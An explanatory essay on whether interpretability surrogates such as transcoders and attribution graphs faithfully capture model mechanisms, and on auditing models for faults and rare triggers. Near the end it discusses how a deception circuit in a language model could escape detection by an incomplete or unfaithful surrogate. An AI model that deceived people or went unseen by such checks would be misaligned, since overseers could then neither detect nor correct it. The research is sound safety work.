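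Matching outputs can't show whether the language model combines its intermediate states much as the surrogate does. A better test would be to change one of those states directly, let the model finish its calculation, and check whether the surrogate predicts the new output.

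## Does fitting a surrogate to a model's internal activity reveal its mechanism?

A surrogate that has to reproduce a network's intermediate values as well as its answers can differ from the network in fewer ways. Program P, for example, couldn't be mistaken for Program Q if it also had to reproduce Q's two steps. Researchers have built large surrogates on this principle and used them to trace how language models reach particular answers. Some of these accounts have passed tests on the original model. But a surrogate can match the values at every layer and still compute them differently from the target, as two small networks with known workings show.

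### From neurons to features

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Two kinds of layer take turns adding to these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process the information at each token using thousands of simple units called neurons.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one idea, but many respond to several unrelated ones. One suspected reason is that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by approximating a list of numbers x as

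x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. In this field, a feature is part of the surrogate, not an input. The autoencoder may have 32 times as many features as x has numbers, but training penalizes it for using more than a few at once. People then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

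An autoencoder describes a network's activations, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer receives and predicts what the layer puts out, again using a few active features. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) says he underappreciated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. A readable autoencoder may describe the activations awkwardly, but it won't mislead anyone about them, whereas a transcoder can be readable and accurate and still misrepresent how the layer computes its output.

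### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, fitted transcoders to two language models made by the AI company Anthropic: an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

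ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared gap between the predicted and real outputs, added up over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. Small errors in each layer's output build up over the layers that follow.

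To study a single prompt, they patch these gaps. They run the original model on the prompt, record each MLP's real output, and add an error term to each prediction:

error = real output − predicted output.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models that handle both images and text. If an MLP outputs 7 and the transcoder predicts 6, the error term is 1. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their recorded values.

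The result is a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is right, because a transcoder that always predicted 0 would match just as well, with an error term of 7.

### How often do replacement models agree with the originals?

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives the 50% figure for cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.

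These numbers can't be ranked against each other because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ. A fidelity figure also means little without knowing how much of the original model the researchers kept, since a replacement model with all its error terms and fixed attention patterns would score 100%.

*DifFRACT* (2026) tested an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], without error terms. The generator still produced the right composition, objects and style when transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs, but it got textures, small objects and sharp edges wrong. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

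### Attribution graphs

In a local replacement model, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The size of each arrow is the strength of the source multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 units of input from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from the word "state" and 2 from error terms. Two of the 9 units then come from something nobody can interpret. No arrows lead into an error term, so we can't trace those two units back any further.

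The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts and then group similar features by hand. The removal typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour the full graph explained.

The graphs fail completely on some prompts. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what led Haiku to refuse. Fixing the attention patterns causes a different failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying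 insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One of their successes involved a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answered "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital, or used a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The other went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

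This graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing Haiku's own internal values. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku no longer answered with a capital.

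They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this as the best available standard for testing an explanation. If the transcoder had misrepresented Haiku's computation, Haiku would probably not have given the predicted answer. They add that the features the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder, so the test still depends partly on the surrogate.

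Some of the other results are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. Suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the researchers calculated the A-to-B arrow from the same fixed weights that carry the effect in the experiment. The researchers therefore learn only whether C and the word respond too. This makes the answer "Sacramento" stronger evidence than the drop in "Texas" after they suppressed "Dallas".

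Researchers also often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength to change an answer, so they may be observing how the model handles values it would never produce itself. The swap shows that a "state" step can determine Haiku's answer, but not how much that step contributed to the original "Austin" compared with the shortcut.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. If changing an internal state makes a model refuse requests, researchers can conclude that the change causes refusals under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the change would work on new kinds of prompt.

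### Why match every layer?

Olah compares the problem to sorting. Two programs can both turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3. One swaps neighbours, passing through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3. The other finds the smallest number and swaps it straight into first place. Their final answers are the same, but comparing the lists after each swap would show the difference. Two programs that had to agree after every step would probably be the same program.

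Transcoders are under a similar constraint. In training, a transcoder receives the real input to each layer, and a single set of features has to predict the layer's real output. If the target computes the state in one layer and the capital in a later one, a transcoder fitted only to the earlier layer can't produce the capital there without mispredicting that layer's output.

A transcoder can match a layer's output and still get the mechanism wrong in two ways. First, different computations can produce the same output, so the transcoder may not compute it the way the layer does. Second, the transcoder only has to match the original model on its training texts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even with no error on those texts, it might have learned a different function that fails on unfamiliar ones. They call a match in mechanism "mechanistic faithfulness" and measure it by comparing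 how the two models respond to deliberate changes in their internal values.

### A memorized data point

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder goes wrong within a single step. (He presents it as preliminary work and asks readers to place low confidence in it.) The target takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

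When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it recovered almost exactly these neurons. He then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, in one case as 5% of the data. The target treats p like any other list. But the transcoder developed a special feature for it, which contributes

p × max(0, λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b).

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, this feature has a strength of 1 when the input is p and contributes exactly the right answer. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted, so they no longer responded to p.

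The penalty for active features explains why. The transcoder needs three active features to handle p without the special feature, but only one with it. Adding the special feature to the dictionary does not itself increase the penalty, which applies only when a feature is active. Olah found that such features formed when the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength was high enough.

A researcher who interpreted this transcoder would conclude that the target had memorized p. But she couldn't dismiss every such feature in a language model's transcoder, because language models do seem to memorize some texts. She would have to find out whether the model had memorized the text or only the transcoder had.

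### Two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders have an additional freedom, because a feature that reads at an early layer can write the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from 2026, shows what can happen. The researchers built a two-layer network to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

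e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1), g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1),

and the second computes

i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum therefore reaches 2, and i is 1, only when both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. It reproduced both layers' outputs for all 16 possible inputs using eight first-layer features, and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and wrote the right values for both layers. The other four activated on inputs in which one of the pairs matched, and cancelled the unwanted values.

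The target and the surrogate respond differently to an intervention on e. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. If we then set e to 0 without changing a, b, c or d, the sum in the target falls to 1 and i falls to 0. The surrogate computes i directly from a, b, c and d, so its i stays at 1.

### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for each feature is proportional to

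tanh(c × length of W × strength),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, c is a constant, and W combines everything the feature writes to all layers. Suppose c and the strength are both 1.

| What the transcoder uses | Length of W | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature that writes equally to two layers | √2, or 1.41 | 0.89 |
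| Two features that write to one layer each | 1 and 1 | 1.52 |

Having an active feature write to a second layer adds only 0.13, while activating a separate feature for that layer adds 0.76. The transcoder therefore does better by skipping the intermediate step, provided it has enough first-layer features to cover the possible inputs. That is easy with sixteen inputs, but the researchers acknowledge that a lookup table may not be feasible for the far more varied inputs of a language model.

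Two commenters questioned how much the example matters. One asked for inputs on which the surrogate gives the wrong output, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently. That is true of Programs P and R, but the intervention on e is a better answer because it gives a wrong prediction that someone could act on.

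A surrogate with a single layer can compute the same function that a model computes in two steps, so it can match the model's outputs while missing the second step. This matters because people use these surrogates to find out which steps a model takes.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

The researchers then looked for signs of the same shortcut in real language models. When they trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, had similar numbers in every layer. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while those in the per-layer graphs came about equally from all layers.

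Cross-layer transcoders are meant to produce some shift towards early layers. If a model computes something early and then repeats it in later layers, a single early feature is a reasonable summary. But in a graph, that summary looks the same as a shortcut that skips a real intermediate step.

The most specific evidence concerns the MIT License, a standard software license that Gemma 2 can recite. At one point the license lists several verbs, and the next word is "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which seemed to work together with a smaller amount of memorization. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features, so a reader would have concluded that Gemma had simply memorized the text.

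The features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts that a language model wrote to contain lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed Gemma's continuation from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license.

This is good evidence that Gemma's output depends on something the cross-layer graph left out. It doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer account is right, and the researchers say the per-layer transcoder could have produced intermediate structure that isn't in Gemma. One commenter thought the case might show only that this particular cross-layer transcoder had missed one feature.

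Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared a cross-layer transcoder with a mechanism that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had partly worked out in 2023. When GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it tends to predict a number above 11. The 2023 study found neurons that raise later years and lower earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Goodfire found relevant features in the transcoder, but some of the most influential ones promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features may correct for this, so the result doesn't prove that the combined mechanism is wrong.

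### Changing the transcoder

One proposed remedy is to add up the lengths of the vectors a feature writes to each layer, instead of using the length of the combined vector. In the example above, a feature that writes to two layers would then have a length of 2. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. One reason may be that tanh levels off, so a length of 2 gives a penalty of 0.96, still much less than 1.52.

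Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps, but the shortcut in the toy model spans only two layers.

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, so they avoid this failure, but not the one Olah described, which happens within a single layer. Their graphs are also harder to use. For one representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% with per-layer ones. The rest came from error terms. When the researchers disturbed the models' internal values, the direction of the effects matched the original model about equally well with both kinds of transcoder.

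It therefore makes sense to build both a per-layer and a cross-layer graph for an important claim. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph was easier to read, but it hid "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced each other. If the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

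### Matching slopes

Olah's main proposal is to match the slopes of the target as well as its outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of these slopes, showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At the memorized point p, raising or lowering one of the first three inputs should change only the corresponding output. With the special feature, all three outputs change together:

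| First three inputs | Target's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

(This assumes that the ordinary features stay off near p.) Calculating the whole Jacobian for a large layer would take a lot of compute, so Olah compared the two models' responses to small changes in random directions. When he added a penalty for the differences, the special feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted.

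A transcoder could still produce a misleading match by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, those neurons also help represent other things, so their slopes will include effects unrelated to the concept.

Real transcoders are far from a perfect match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the similarity between the two Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means they have the same pattern. The transcoder scored about 0.3, and nearly all of this came from "neuron features", which closely copy a single neuron of the original. The other features alone scored only about 0.05.

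They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of 1 million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those were neuron features. If a feature appears in one training run but not the other, it is hard to argue that the model itself uses that feature.

When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple correction to their combined output, the model's predictions changed less than with a transcoder. This suggests that the original neurons may be a better basis for studying mechanism than many researchers thought. But transcoders were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. The transcoder feature they selected was most active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases tested, while the same was true of neurons for almost none of the phrases.

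Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting a transcoder's features at the directions of real neurons. After training, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron in what they read, compared with 11% when the starting values were random. This makes the features easier to connect to the original, but they didn't test whether interventions on such a transcoder predict the original's behaviour better. In their preliminary evidence on cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, which is consistent with the toy model.

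### Controls on random networks

Researchers often judge features by how readable they are. A language model writes a description of a feature from example texts, then uses the description to predict which highlighted words activate the feature. A high score on this test shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the target model may not have learned anything that corresponds to the feature.

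Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by replacing the weights of language models with random numbers. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the original and randomized versions of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the readability scores were similar in many settings. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

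A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it preserves some of the structure of the text it receives. If a word always enters as the same list of numbers, a feature can respond to that word even after the list has passed through random layers. Heap and colleagues found that features of the randomized models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they represented something more abstract. The gap in readability scores between trained and randomized models was larger for the smallest models.

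In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the surrogate instead of the target, holding parts of an autoencoder at or near random values and training the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing specific facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

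Another experiment used data generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth kind recovered 43%.

Both sets of experiments used autoencoders, so someone would need to repeat them with transcoders to know how far the results carry over. The Dallas test is harder to pass than a readability test, since a randomized Haiku wouldn't answer "Austin" in the first place. But the editing scores show that an intervention can succeed even when the surrogate's features are close to random. A useful control would be to repeat an intervention with features from a partly random transcoder and see whether the predicted answer still appears.

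### Testing many interventions

The Dallas experiments tested a few arrows that researchers had chosen as interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also tested arrows in bulk. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured how the values of downstream features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Some of that agreement comes from direct effects, which this kind of experiment is almost certain to confirm.

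In a broader test, they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. Both measures got worse with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. A graph is therefore more reliable for what a feature does in the next layer or two than for a long chain of effects, so researchers should test the end of a long chain on the original model.

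## Can a surrogate find a model's faults, or show that it has none?

Before using its network, the lender may want to know whether the network has faults, such as underestimating risk for some group of borrowers. A faithful surrogate copies the network's faults, so the analyst may be able to spot them in the surrogate, and she can check anything suspicious by querying the network. She learns much less if she finds nothing suspicious.

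### Comparing a surrogate with real outcomes

A surrogate shows what the target does, but an analyst can identify a fault only by comparing that behavior with a standard. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) fitted two models of the same readable type to data on the same people, one to predict the target's risk scores and the other to predict what later happened to those people. Where the two models differ, the target may be wrong.

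They first tried this on targets whose contents they knew. One was a simple formula for estimating whether someone stopped by the police had a weapon. The surrogate recovered its three coefficients and gave every other input a coefficient of zero. Another was a Chicago police score. The surrogate had 16 inputs and gave importance only to the 8 that the police say the score uses.

For COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for prior offences but different effects for sex and youth. The surrogate gave women a higher risk than the outcomes justified. It also gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although their risk seemed highest in the outcome data. Tan and colleagues treat such differences as leads that need further testing. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so either model could be wrong about them. COMPAS may also use inputs that the researchers didn't have.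 The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, and if the target model had the same bias, comparing the two models would show no difference.

### A blind test on stroke patients

To measure how often an audit finds faults, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Liu and Yang built such models from the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regressions, neural networks and two kinds built from decision trees) to predict death within six months, and the same four to predict death or dependency. They kept these eight models unchanged and made three faulty copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

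OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run calculations and get a prediction for any patient it made up, but it couldn't see inside the model. It had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems and any unexpected relationships. It was told to report three kinds of problem, but not that anyone had planted them.

| Planted fault | Effect on the model | Runs in which Astra found it |
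|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Too low a risk for patients with two or three particular characteristics | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | A factor such as age lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden step | The risk jumps or drops above some age, blood pressure or delay before treatment | 24 of 24 |

The faults were large. For the groups and the steps, Liu and Yang changed the log-odds by 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an outcome happens to the chance that it doesn't. Lowering it by 1 reduces a risk of 30% to 14%.

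Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a more conventional formula that an analyst might fit. They were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the conventional formula. Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

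Liu and Yang wrote a program to find the faults, and it found all 24, also using only queries. They knew which kinds of fault to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them.

### Why most of the reports failed

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports by querying the models, and 655 of them (60%) failed. They had expected about 10% to fail.

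Their check, fixed in advance, measured a model's average behaviour. A step or a misjudged group passed only if it shifted the log-odds by at least 0.25. Astra often reported smaller effects, or effects on one type of patient. Liu and Yang later sorted the failed reports and found that 412 described something present in the model but too small to pass. Nearly all of these were steps in the models built from trees, whose predictions always move in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 30% to 33%. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not on average.

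They couldn't find the remaining 164 in the models, 15% of the reports they checked. Claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction were the least reliable, with 62 of 113 not found in the models.

Astra's reports were a poor guide to whether a model was faulty. Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems per run for the models without a planted fault and 10.0 for the models with one. When Astra found a planted fault, it nearly always listed that fault first, so a user who checked the list from the top would find it quickly. But it listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on the models without planted faults. In 11 of those runs, Liu and Yang couldn't find the first problem listed in the model.

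The unexpected relationships were no better as discoveries about patients. A faithful description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, and only 11% of these relationships held in later patients. A regression scan of the original patient data produced a shorter list of 101 relationships, of which 28% held. That comparison favours the scan, which listed only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a test on the original patients, 33% of Astra's held and 30% of the scan's. After they removed duplicates, 19 of Astra's relationships had held, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

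Liu and Yang tested one language model on one dataset. The dataset is public, so Astra's training data may have included some of the trial's results. More importantly, the faults were artificial and large, and the instructions named the kinds to look for. The study therefore can't show what Astra would find without that guidance.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to expect worse results in that case. The researchers trained image models to rely on misleading signals, then tested three types of explanation method. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to signals that the model didn't use.

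### Clearing a healthy model

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), seems more encouraging. They trained networks on simulated patients, some with a planted relationship and some without. When Astra had a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs that had one and reported none in the other 21. It did as well with queries alone as with access to the network's weights.

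But this study counted a false alarm only when Astra reported a strong effect in one of the two places where the researchers might have planted one. Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run for networks with nothing planted, and these were small irregularities that the networks really had. Whether such a network is free of faults depends on how large an irregularity the user will accept.

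In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) found it harder to confirm that healthy networks had no faults than to find the faults in broken ones. They had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, read the weights of small networks that check radiotherapy requests against four written rules. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones before the researchers made it answer. Of the other three, it tentatively called one healthy, wrongly reported a fault in another, and never reached a verdict on the last.

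Checking these networks directly against the rules worked much better. The rules were exact, so Nusrat and Nusrat could write them as a program and compare its answers with each network's on about 400,000 requests. This separated every faulty network from every healthy one, and running all 21 networks took 0.4 seconds. Formal verification could go further, since it either proves that a network follows a rule for every possible input or finds an exception. But the computation it requires grows quickly with the size of the network, and it needs an exact statement of what the network should do. A lender has no such statement, because nobody knows the right score for each borrower.

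### One example is enough to prove a fault

Suppose the analyst's surrogate suggests that the network accepts people with five late payments if they have a new job. She can test this by entering such a person into the network. If the network accepts them, she has found a fault, however inaccurate the surrogate is. To show that the network has no faults, she would need to know what it does for every possible borrower. She can't learn this from a surrogate that matches the network only approximately, or only on the borrowers she tested.

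In the stroke study, for example, the conventional formula had almost the same form as the logistic regressions, but no terms for the combinations of symptoms whose risk Liu and Yang had lowered. Its R² was still at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, including the two with those faults. Anyone who read only the formula would have missed these faults, which affected 7% of patients in one model and 11% in the other.

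If a surrogate is certain to agree with its target on every input, a surrogate with no faults proves that the target has none. The method that turns a random forest into an identical single tree guarantees this agreement. Testing every input can also establish it when there are very few, as with the lender's four kinds of application form.

### One input in a million

Some faults appear only when an input meets an unusual condition, known as a trigger. Suppose the network works normally except for one application in a million, to which it gives a score of 0 regardless of risk. If the analyst tests n random applications, the chance that she misses the fault is

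(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000).

| Random applications tested | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% |

She needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. More generally, if n random tests reveal nothing, she can be 95% confident only that the fault affects no more than about 3 in every n applications. (She also has to recognize the fault when she sees it, which is easy for a score of 0 but might not be for a score that is 15 points too low.)

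A surrogate fitted to 100,000 of these applications would probably have no example of the fault to learn from. Missing the fault would also hardly affect the surrogate's fidelity. If the fault lowers scores by 50 points and the scores have a standard deviation of 20, missing it reduces R² by about 0.000006. A high R² guarantees little about how well a surrogate matches the model on small groups, and this is an extreme case.

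Faults this rare matter when a model is heavily used. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would occur about a thousand times in every billion.

Random testing also underestimates how often a fault will occur when someone knows the trigger, since that person can use it every time. But an auditor with an idea of where to look can do much better than chance. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to pass certain incomplete requests if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. In their random sample, at most about one request in 400 would meet both conditions, so 150 random requests would miss the trigger at least 69% of the time. Claude, which could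 choose up to 150 requests itself, found the trigger in one of the three networks. It found the trigger in a different network by reading the weights.

### Can borrowers check their own explanations?

Borrowers usually can't query the lender's network. They know only the decisions and explanations they received, but they could pool these and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases this would take.

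They treat a local explanation as a simple model together with the region where it is supposed to hold. For example, E's explanation might be that the lender refuses everyone with two or more late payments and debt payments between 20% and 30% of income. If the lender accepted another borrower in that region, the explanation is wrong about that person. The borrowers want to estimate how many of the lender's explanations are wrong too often within the regions where they are supposed to hold.

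This works only if other borrowers fall in the same regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. They show that a simple method works with enough cases, but that with too few, any method of auditing has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations. If E's region contains one borrower in 100,000 and 10,000 borrowers pool their letters, there is about a 90% chance that the pool contains nobody else from E's region.

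The region an explanation covers can become extremely small when there are many inputs. In one artificial example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. If an explanation of a point on the outer sphere separates the answers with a flat boundary, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or its region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

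Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in complex settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Query access would help a lot, because an auditor could make up as many neighbours of E as she liked. She would still need to be careful, since people can design explanations to mislead.

Even a correct local explanation may rule out very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation rules out any previously possible pattern of predictions on other cases. If the user knows only that the target is a smooth function, its slope at one point rules out nothing, because the function can still take any value elsewhere. SHAP values likewise rule out nothing if the target could be a decision tree of any size. Explaining any finite number of additional cases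 doesn't solve the problem.

Explanations do become informative if the user knows that the target is simple. Suppose a network gives a borrower a score of 44, and the score rises by 0.3 for each extra percentage point of income spent on debt. From this alone, the borrower can't be certain of anything about the score after cutting that spending by 10 percentage points. But if the lender can guarantee that the slope never changes by more than 0.01 per percentage point, the new score must be between 40.5 and 41.5, and the borrower can be sure of another refusal. The guarantee has to come from knowledge of the network, since the explanation doesn't contain it.

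### If nobody finds a "deception circuit"

AI safety researchers hope to use surrogates of internal activity to find out whether a language model has mechanisms for deceiving people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that if they found no "deception circuits" in such a surrogate, they couldn't conclude that the model has none, because the surrogate may produce the same outputs in a different way than the model does.

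In the small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), the second layer carried out a step of the computation, but the cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature. A researcher who looked for that step in the transcoder would have reported that it didn't exist.

A surrogate can also contain a mechanism that the target lacks. Olah's transcoder, for example, had a special feature for a data point that the target hadn't memorized. Researchers are more likely to catch this mistake than a missing mechanism, because they can change the corresponding values in the target and check whether its output changes as the surrogate predicts. When the surrogate is missing a mechanism, it doesn't show them which values to change.

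The search is usually incomplete too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation, so a deception circuit could be in the other 70%. A team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour could also miss features that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions. The review recommends that researchers state what they searched, for example by reporting that they found no deception circuit among the parts of a graph with the top 10% of attribution scores. It also recommends adding behavioural tests and, where possible, formal verification.

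*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* raises the question of how much of a model researchers would need to understand to rule out deception, and whether even 99.99% would be enough. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including anything hidden there. In effect, they would use the surrogate instead of the target, so a fault that existed only in the target could do no harm.

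Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for only about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A more basic objection was that a surrogate's features may carry information that their descriptions leave out, so people might understand the surrogate less well than they thought. The surrogate would also have to be good enough to do the target's job. The replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer model is far from good enough, since it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

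## Is an approximate model an explanation at all?

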